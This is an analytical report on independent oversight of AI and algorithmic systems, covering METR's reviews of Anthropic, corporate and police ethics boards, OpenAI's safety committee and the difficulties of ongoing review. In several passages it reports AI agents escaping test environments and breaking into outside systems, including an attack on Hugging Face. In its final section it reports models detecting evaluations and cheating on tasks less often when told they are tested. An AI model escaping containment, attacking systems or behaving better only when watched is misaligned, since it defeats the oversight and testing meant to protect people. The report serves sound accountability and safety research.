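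Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, draws on experience as a board member to assess what AI oversight would need. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before their ship came within earshot of the Sirens, because he knew he would later want to steer towards them. Similarly, a company that means to accept its reviewers' findings should give up the power to dismiss them before it has a valuable product to defend. Cross-check suggests that the company should also commit in advance to what the reviewers may see, since it will be least willing to share embarrassing documents. The Oversight Board itself appealed to AI developers on 1 October in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The board is hardly neutral, because it would be an obvious model for any new body.

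Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, oversees the company through its board rather than by reviewing AI systems. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they could elect a majority of the board within four years. They are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Managers who wanted to remove a troublesome director would therefore have to persuade people whom they did not appoint and who gain nothing from a higher share price.

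The trust has two weaknesses. A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company has filed to sell shares to the public, so the shareholders may soon be different people. The trustees also have other jobs and rely on the company for much of what they know about it. They can choose a director who will ask hard questions about a model, but that director will need someone else to examine the model.

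### What METR saw and what it could publish

The *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic divided the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop the problems the company knows about from causing a catastrophe.

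METR published its opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples withheld from the public. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The withheld examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

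An engineer might likewise agree that a bridge is safe this winter because only cyclists use it, while rejecting the builder's calculations of its strength. That agreement would be little reason to trust the bridge once lorries start to cross. The rating alone does not show this kind of disagreement, and someone who read only the public report would have had a higher opinion of the monitoring than METR did.

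Anthropic had the right to block this review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. By then the terms had changed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to its own employees' access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

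The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the same access to check another part of the August report. The differences from October are large:

| | 20 October | 5 November |
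|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal version of the risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do to the text | Block it or cut any part | Cut non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |
| What Anthropic cut | Nothing | From the assessment of research speed, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
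| What METR concluded | Risk from misalignment probably low, but poorly supported | Catastrophic risk from automated research low as of mid-July, but the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold |

METR learned much more the second time but had to leave much more out. Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, because publishing a technique that speeds up AI research could increase the risk that METR was there to assess. But the cuts mean that readers have to take METR's word on the most important points. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

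A reviewer's word is easier to trust in a field with agreed methods. A financial auditor can give an opinion in a few lines because readers know which accounting rules the auditor applied. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Two competent evaluators could interpret the same hidden evidence differently, and the public could not judge between them.

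METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and none of the four had the right to approve the overall report. A reviewer that works with several companies loses less if one of them takes offence and withdraws. METR describes the exercise as a pilot and did not design it to hold the companies firmly to account.

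### Friends, funders and numbers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the government supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Gyges (2026) criticises the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can remove METR's staff whenever it wants. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

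Gyges also lists METR's ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for its research. Gyges thinks this access is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Much of that programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

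Some of this is guilt by association, and Gyges gives no example of a finding that METR softened. METR's record suggests that it doesn't soften its findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and it prepared an updated review because it expected the company to revise the public text. It criticised Anthropic again in October and November. But both of those later reviews accepted the company's main conclusion that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would accept that conclusion if the risk really was low, but a friendly one would accept it even if it wasn't, so the record alone can't settle whether METR softens its findings.

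Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment and with its internal tools. This is a kind of operational dependence, even if it is the only practical way to see so much. Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so METR's friendships need not affect every review.

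The company could fix the most serious of these weaknesses without giving up any secrets. It could sign a multi-year contract that it can't end because of an unwelcome finding. The developers could also pay into a common fund that hires and assigns evaluators, much as the experiment in Gujarat did. All six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors. Those auditors will face the same pressures, and the accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

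### Should outsiders verify what companies claim?

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. One is that no one independent of developers has to verify their safety claims. The committee praises the testing done by the AI Security Institute, a government body, but the institute is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to the committee, voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

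Independence matters most in the last of these. An outside check takes some time but changes little unless it disagrees with the company's own assessment. The company then has to choose between its own staff, whose assessment allows it to launch, and a public body that it may lawfully ignore. The committee concludes that government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

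Its other argument is economic. AI can raise productivity only if people use it, and they will not use it if they do not trust it. The committee thinks AI agents recently damaged that trust by breaking out of test environments, getting into government systems and bypassing safeguards. Fewer people will believe a company that says it has fixed such problems than someone with no financial stake who says the same. This is plausible, though an inspector who was respected but superficial would also raise trust.

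The committee acknowledges that the most advanced models come mostly from companies in the United States and China, outside the reach of British law. Parliament could bar those companies from the British market, but it can't easily send inspectors to their offices.

Companies can reply that outsiders create security risks. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because malicious people could use it and because some of it, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Every additional person with access could leak something or fall for a fake email. Six evaluators add little risk at a company with thousands of employees, although they may see the work of more teams than most employees do. Working on the company's own equipment, as METR's staff do, limits what they can take away.

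Outside testing can also be dangerous if the model isn't properly contained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems happened during tests that one outside partner had built. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The AI Security Institute has also reported an incident from its own testing of a Claude model. Anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities, inside or outside the company, needs to contain it as carefully as the developer should.

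The other objection is that outsiders lack context. Because they don't know what is normal, they may mistake something harmless for a warning sign or miss a serious one. This is often true of a reviewer who visits for two days, but the objection is less convincing when reviewers have months and can talk to staff. Insiders don't always know how to interpret the evidence either. METR reports that much of what it saw for its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face as saying that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

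Outside reviewers can also prompt an organisation to recheck its own work. Anthropic had found three of the four break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of records that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, and they discovered the fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

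## Advice, veto and the power to stop a system

A competent, independent reviewer can report a serious fault and still watch the system launch unchanged. What happens to the finding depends largely on the review body's authority, which comes in roughly five levels:

| Authority | How a finding changes the decision | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | A manager reads it and agrees | The team asks for comments just before launch, when changes cost too much |
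| Advice that managers must answer | Managers who can't think of a good reason to refuse may fix the fault | They send a stock reply, such as "we have noted your concerns" |
| Advice that the organisation publishes with its answer | Journalists, politicians and affected people can judge the answer and press for a change | The organisation publishes after launch, or leaves out the important part as confidential |
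| Approval required before use | The system stays off until the team fixes the fault | The team labels the system low-impact or a pilot, or appeals to a senior executive |
| Power to halt a system in use | The reviewers order staff to switch it off | Managers withhold the monitoring figures, or say that nobody can do the work without the system |

Managers can defeat any of these by disbanding the review body.

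Suppose the housing council's reviewers had discovered a week before launch that the tool ranked people who need adapted homes forty places too low. If they could only comment, the head of housing could still launch on schedule. If the head of housing had to answer them in writing, postponing the launch might be easier than explaining why those applicants should wait longer. If the council had to publish the exchange, a disability charity could take it to a councillor. All three arrangements depend on persuading or embarrassing somebody, but a rule requiring the reviewers' approval would keep the tool off even if neither happened.

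A body that could only approve launches could not have stopped the system when the vendor's update made the ranking worse in the fourth month. Stopping a system also requires another way to do its work. The council's officers could still rank applicants by hand, but a hospital whose staff have forgotten the old procedure may be unable to obey an order to stop.

People can bypass reviewers without acting in bad faith. A team that builds a tool for eleven months and requests a review in the twelfth may have broken no rule, but a change that would have taken a day in the first month may now prevent the launch.

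### Axon's armed drones

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI Ethics Board in 2018. Its members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Axon committed to consulting them but not to following their advice.

For some years, Axon often followed its AI ethics board's advice. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists decisions that the members believed they had influenced. Axon kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and promoted laws to control the use of licence plate readers.

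The board then spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would have used the drones only where they might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The members knew Axon could overrule them, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

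On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop armed drones for schools and other public places, along with live-streaming surveillance cameras. Axon's ethics board had never evaluated this use, and its members had pleaded with the company to pull back. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, defended the plan because he thought the drones could save lives and that the public debate about school safety needed to include the idea.

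The board's vote had not prevented Axon from announcing the product, but Axon halted the project within days, after a public outcry and the resignation of nine of the 12 board members on 6 June. Reviewers can use resignation to apply pressure only once, however, and they leave the company's next idea to others.

In late 2022, Axon created a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products, according to Schuett and colleagues. The former board members later published their reasons for voting against the drone through the Policing Project, and wrote that Axon was still pushing for weaponised drones. The Markup reported that the company bought a maker of military drones in 2023. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon had followed the board's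 advice on facial recognition for six years, but it was not obliged to keep doing so.

### Advice in public at West Midlands Police

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has a data laboratory that builds predictive tools. In 2019 the region's Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who holds the force to account, set up an ethics committee to review the laboratory's projects. Under the commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee advises the commissioner and the chief constable. It has no power to approve or stop a project, but the commissioner publishes its minutes and most of its papers.

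Some of the published documents include the answers given to committee members. In one from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020), a member wanted outside lawyers to reassess the legal advice on a project about modern slavery. The reply was that the advice came from the police's own legal service, that there was no known precedent for going elsewhere, and that it wasn't clear what a second opinion would add. The committee didn't get the outside review, but anyone can read the reply and decide whether it is good enough.

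*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) examined the committee's influence using its documents and 26 interviews. Marion Oswald, who led the study, has chaired the committee since it began, so the study is not independent of the committee. Still, police staff as well as committee members described projects that changed or ended because of the committee.

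The clearest example is a tool meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. Its developers said its predictions were right 54 per cent of the time, and the committee repeatedly told them that this wasn't good enough. The developers then discovered an error in the code, and the real figure was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections. The members hadn't found the error, but because they had objected to the weak result, police had not yet started visiting people on the basis of the tool's predictions.

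The committee also worried about stop-and-search records in a tool that predicts serious reoffending. The laboratory removed records of searches that had found nothing, and a police interviewee said the tool was no less accurate without the data that had caused concern.

Other disagreements lasted much longer. In November 2022 the laboratory proposed adding data about people whom police suspected but had not charged. Its staff expected this to help them prevent crime. Committee members worried about the presumption of innocence and about how many more people the tool might flag as high-risk. The two sides were still discussing it in June 2024.

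One police interviewee complained that the laboratory had finished tools that nobody was using because staff were "waiting for permission", although the decision belonged to the chief constable. The committee was advisory, but it had acquired something close to a veto because people treated it as if it had one. It also influenced ideas before its meetings, as laboratory staff described warning colleagues that they weren't prepared to put certain ideas to the committee as they stood.

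Outsiders can't easily check how far this influence goes. Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically recorded whether the force had followed the committee's recommendations. One member could not tell whether the process was more than "tick-box compliance". Another interviewee said that staff sometimes revised a project without fixing the problem because they had not understood the objection.

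The West Midlands Police ethics committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes its review of a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. After members raised concerns, the force made the chatbot tell callers that they weren't speaking to a real person and let them bypass it to reach one. The panel also reviewed a tool for predicting serious harm from stalking and asked to see it again after further development. These changes are useful, but the panel wrote the report itself and included no example of advice that the force had rejected.

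### OpenAI's committee with the power to halt releases

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. That September it re-formed the committee without Altman and with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The new committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. This was far more power than the police committee had, and more than committees of directors are promised under the White House accord.

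The committee gained further legal support in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a list of undertakings in return for not objecting. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the corporation's directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters, including the committee's decisions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the corporation's board within a year. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

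Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, called the eventual restructuring a substantial improvement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), partly because the non-profit could halt a model's release. But it is hard for directors to ignore the company's finances when judging a model's safety if they also run the company and approve its revenue targets.

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety research, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the one-year deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published that October, notes that of 11 directors, only Christiano and Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board. It accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirement, but not that it has solved the conflict of interest.

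The public knows little about how the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The committee may have insisted on the cancellation, or managers may have decided on it before the committee had to intervene.

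The power to block a release also can't prevent damage that a model causes before release. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The duty to consider only the mission isn't limited to releases, so it should also apply to testing, but it can affect a decision about testing only if the directors know there is one to make.

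They depend on staff for that, and OpenAI has repeatedly broken up the teams that specialised in such risks, which it could do without changing the committee's formal powers. According to The Next Web, it disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, the AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The Preparedness team, which oversaw catastrophic risks, was disbanded in August 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Some of the work may continue elsewhere in the company. Safety staff who join a research group may have more say in its daily decisions, but they then report to the people whose work they are supposed to question.

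### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight researchers and clinicians, most of whom work on mental health or on how technology affects children. They advise on what healthy interaction with AI looks like for people of different ages. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions, so the council can't block them. Critics pointed out that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, although ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users had been one of the main reasons for concern.

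On the same day, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the council had unanimously opposed the plan at a January meeting. Its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. OpenAI still intended to go ahead then, but later in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

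The experts eventually got the result they wanted, as Axon's board had. Their advice may not have been the reason, since employees and investors also had doubts. The public learned of the advice only through the press. If OpenAI had been required to publish the advice with a response, parents could have compared the two in January.

### The argument for a veto

Of these four bodies, the police committee has the longest public record of bringing about change, although it cannot compel anyone to act. This is weak evidence against a veto. The police force chose to publish its reviewers' criticism, so it was probably unusually willing to listen, and it had no competitor about to launch the same tool.

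The main argument for a veto is that managers facing a deadline tend to override advice. Suppose a bank will pay a penalty of $200,000 if its new loan-scoring program is a month late. Reviewers estimate a 10 per cent chance that a fault in the program will cost borrowers $5 million, and fixing it would delay the program by a month. The expected harm is $500,000, which is more than the penalty, so the bank should wait. But if the reviewers can only advise, the decision stays with a manager who has a strong reason to discount their advice. The manager is sure to be blamed for the penalty, while the harm will probably never happen and would fall on borrowers if it did.

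A veto also affects what happens when reviewers haven't finished by the launch date. The launch goes ahead if they only give advice, but waits if their approval is required. The need for approval gives the team a good reason to involve reviewers early and give them what they need. Reviewers with a veto may get most of their results in these early conversations and seldom have to refuse anything.

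Organisations can most easily give up the power to overrule reviewers, like the power to dismiss them, before they have a product to defend. Within days of a national tragedy, when the pressure to offer a solution was greatest, Axon broke its promise to consult its board.

### The argument against

Delay doesn't usually harm the reviewers themselves. If they approve a tool that harms someone, people will ask how they missed the fault, but someone whom a blocked tool would have protected will probably never know. Even conscientious reviewers may therefore refuse too many tools. One of the police interviewees thought the West Midlands committee paid close attention to privacy and discrimination but less to how much harm a tool could prevent. If such a committee had a veto, victims of crime could lose a useful tool without anyone having considered their interests.

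A veto can also blur accountability. When reviewers only advise, it's at least clear who made the decision. At present the chief constable decides whether West Midlands Police uses a tool, the commissioner can hold the chief constable to account, and voters can remove the commissioner. If the unelected ethics committee had to approve each tool and an approved one led to wrongful arrests, the chief constable could blame the committee, and the committee could blame the laboratory for leaving something out of its briefing.

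The last objection is that people hide problems from anyone who can stop their project. Suppose a team knows of ten faults. It tells an advisory body about all ten, and managers agree to fix six, so the system launches with four. If the body can block the launch, the team might admit to only four faults. The reviewers insist on fixing those, and the system launches with six. In this example, the veto does better only if the reviewers learn of more than six faults, either from the team or by finding them themselves.

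None of these objections seems decisive for a high-impact system, but they affect how an organisation should write the rules. Concealment is less of a problem if reviewers run their own tests and the organisation punishes people more severely for hiding a fault than for the fault itself. The organisation could also let teams get confidential advice early on from people who will not vote on the launch. Setting a deadline for the reviewers' decision and requiring them to say exactly what the team must change to get approval both limit the harm from delay.

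The organisation can also let a review body delay a launch without giving it the final decision. The British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop the elected House of Commons from eventually passing them. A review body could similarly hold a launch for 30 days, after which a named senior official could override it by publishing reasons and accepting responsibility for the risk. That official should not be the person who promised the launch date. Because the reasons are published, readers will be able to see if overrides become routine.

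This arrangement is probably best for most high-impact systems, because it discourages companies from ignoring the reviewers but doesn't let the reviewers block a useful tool indefinitely. It works less well when a mistake could kill many people or be irreversible, since a company racing its competitors may be willing to publish a reason and launch anyway. A full veto is easier to justify in those cases.

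### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026 he announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned, writing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The dispute raised the question of how much formal powers can do when a company's culture works against them.

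Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that its inevitable failures became more dangerous as its models became more capable (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He didn't accuse his colleagues of incompetence or bad intentions. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. A week later, he told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

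OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

The reply describes controls, but Robinson's complaint was about the habits of the people who use them. OpenAI could fairly point out that it had cancelled the Astra launch only days earlier, which a company that cared solely about speed would not have done. Robinson could answer that one cancelled launch, at a time of intense public concern, is weak evidence of how the company treats less conspicuous warnings. He is a former employee who saw 12 launches from the inside, but others may have seen them differently.

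Operators at a nuclear plant have formal authority to shut down the reactor, and their training and managers encourage them to use it when in doubt, so nuclear power doesn't show whether formal powers or culture matter more. An operator who expected to lose a promotion over an unnecessary shutdown would hesitate even with the authority to order one.

People can sometimes make up for weak formal powers by persuasion. The advocates of responsible AI whom Duran and colleagues interviewed persuaded coworkers by connecting it to business goals and to values those coworkers already held. The paper also cites research suggesting that regularly raising ethical concerns at work makes it easier for others to do so, especially if leaders join in. But this takes constant effort, much of it unpaid, and is less likely than a written power to survive a change of leader, because the next leader may not be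 interested.

A committee with formal powers still depends on people to pass on bad news. According to California's complaint, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The company has said that it did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Even a committee with full authority to halt those agents could not have done so in time, because nobody would have told it that they had escaped.

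## Why AI systems are hard to keep under review

Unlike a drug, an AI system can change after a hospital approves it, even if nobody there alters it. The patients may also change while the system stays the same. An approval therefore covers one version of a system, used for one purpose on one group of people, and reviewers need to know when any of these changes. Some faults are also hard to find at the time of approval.

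### Faults that nobody can read in the code

If housing software adds ten points for each child under five, a lawyer can find that rule in the code and object to it. A trained model has no such line of code and computes each score from millions or billions of numbers set during training. Even the model's developers usually can't tell from those numbers how it will treat an unusual case, so reviewers have to test it on cases and examine the results.

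Reviewers can never test an AI system on every possible input. An application form with 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible sets of answers, so a test on 2,000 old applications covers at most 0.2 per cent of them. Most of the untested sets will never occur, but a few may belong to families the system would harm.

*From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that outlines brain tumours on scans for surgeons. Researchers usually score it by how much its outline overlaps with an expert's. Software with an excellent average score could still draw a tumour's edge a few millimetres too far, next to an area that controls speech. Saini and colleagues want developers to write down which errors would be unacceptable before they tune the model, and to run it in the background before surgeons rely on it. This helps reviewers check for dangerous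 errors instead of relying on averages, but they can only check for errors that somebody has thought of.

### New patients and changed data

A model can become less useful in a new setting. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) discusses AI that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly. An alert threshold that suits patients referred to a specialist may produce far too many false alarms at a family doctor's practice.

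Suppose the model flags 90 per cent of patients who have the condition and 10 per cent of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients referred to a heart clinic, 200 might have it. The model flags 180 of them and 80 others, so 69 per cent of its alerts are correct. Of 1,000 patients at a family practice, perhaps 20 have it. The model flags 18 of them and 98 others, so only 16 per cent of its alerts are correct. Every flagged patient needs a heart scan, so false alarms may make patients who have the condition wait longer for theirs.

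Data can also change when the people it describes have not. If a council redesigns its form so that the computer stores a skipped question as "no", applicants who skip the question about disability may drop down the housing list.

The usual remedy is to test the model in each new setting, then keep comparing its predictions with what happened, separately for important groups. If the model estimates that 500 people each have a 10 per cent risk of having a condition, about 50 of them should have it. This comparison can be slow. For example, a bank may wait two years to learn which borrowers default. Until then, it can monitor the data entered into the model. A sudden fall in applicants' average income means that either the applicants or the form has changed.

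### Updates from the supplier

Many organisations use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can replace it remotely. An update can leave the overall figures unchanged but harm different people. Suppose the old and new versions each make 15 errors on the same 500 test cases, with only five errors in common. Both versions are 97 per cent accurate, yet ten people whom the old version treated correctly now get a wrong result. Reviewers would need to know if eight of those ten people used wheelchairs, but the overall accuracy figure would not show it.

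Ngwu thinks a hospital should keep a record, separate from the vendor's, of which version it is running. A contract can require the supplier to notify the customer of updates and let it return to the previous version. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can agree with the regulator in advance on certain changes and how it will test them. Saini and colleagues propose sending each major update back to an earlier stage of testing.

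Refusing all updates is a poor solution, since hospitals that kept the old sepsis model also kept its faults. A security fix may be too urgent to wait for a full review. Reviewers can save a set of test cases, rerun them on the day of the update, and examine the update more thoroughly later.

### Uses that nobody submitted

A ranking tool does one job, but a general-purpose model will attempt almost any task its users give it. If the council approves a chatbot for drafting letters, a social worker might paste in notes on 12 families and ask which one to visit first. The answer could affect a child's safety, but nobody sends the review body a proposal because the council hasn't bought new software. The risk also changes if someone connects the chatbot to the council's email or case records.

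Reviewers can approve particular uses of a chatbot instead of the whole product, list the uses they prohibit, and then check how people use it. They could read a random sample of conversations with the names removed, or ask staff, who will be more candid if their answers don't get them into trouble. Blocking case notes from a council's chatbot would be more reliable. But if social workers have too little time to plan their visits, some may use a chatbot on their own phones instead, where the council can't see it.

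### Information that suppliers keep back

A supplier may refuse to disclose what data it used to train a model, perhaps to protect a trade secret. Reviewers then can't tell whether their test cases were in the training data. Saini and colleagues note that research on tumour-outlining models often reuses the same public collections of scans. If a hospital tests a product on one of these collections, the product may have been trained on the same scans, and the results may overstate how well it works on new ones.

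The hospital can avoid this by testing the product on its own scans from last month, and can make disclosure of the most important facts a condition of purchase. If the supplier still refuses, reviewers can limit their approval to what they could check. They should also treat the refusal as a mildly bad sign, because a supplier with good results usually wants to share them.

### The same error for everyone

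A review body at one organisation can miss harm that arises when several organisations use the same AI model. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject only one good applicant in 1,000. If they all follow the same model, all three reject the same one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so a review body at any one of them would not see the difference.

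In a 2021 paper, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called the use of the same algorithm by many firms "algorithmic monoculture". They showed that sharing an algorithm can make the firms' hiring worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment.

An organisation can limit the damage by introducing a system in one district first and by sending appeals to someone who hasn't seen the score. It also needs records that let it find everyone the system affected. However, a single repair can correct a shared error for everybody, whereas retraining 50 housing officers might take months.

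### More systems than reviewers can read

AI has made software much quicker to write, so project teams can produce proposals faster than reviewers can examine them. If 12 proposals arrive each month and reviewers can handle 10, 24 are waiting after a year, and a new proposal waits more than two months. Reviewers can clear the queue by spending less time on each proposal, but outsiders may not notice that the reviews are worse until something goes wrong.

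Rechecking approved systems eventually takes even more time. Suppose each system in use needs one day of review every three months. Ten systems take 40 days a year, but 200 take 800 days, the work of about four full-time reviewers, even if no new proposals arrive. Automatic monitoring helps, as do shared tests for systems that use the same model. An organisation should also retire systems that people no longer need, and count the time for future rechecks when it considers each new one.

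### Models that recognise a test

With frontier models, reviewers also have to consider whether the model behaves differently because it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This figure does not measure how often the model's behaviour changed as a result.

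Anthropic tried to measure how often a Claude model's awareness of being tested affected its choices by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether it made the model behave better or worse. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

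One small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look better behaved than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated on a task in 34 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

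OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. peralice's sentence also revealed the purpose of the test, so the two findings may be compatible.

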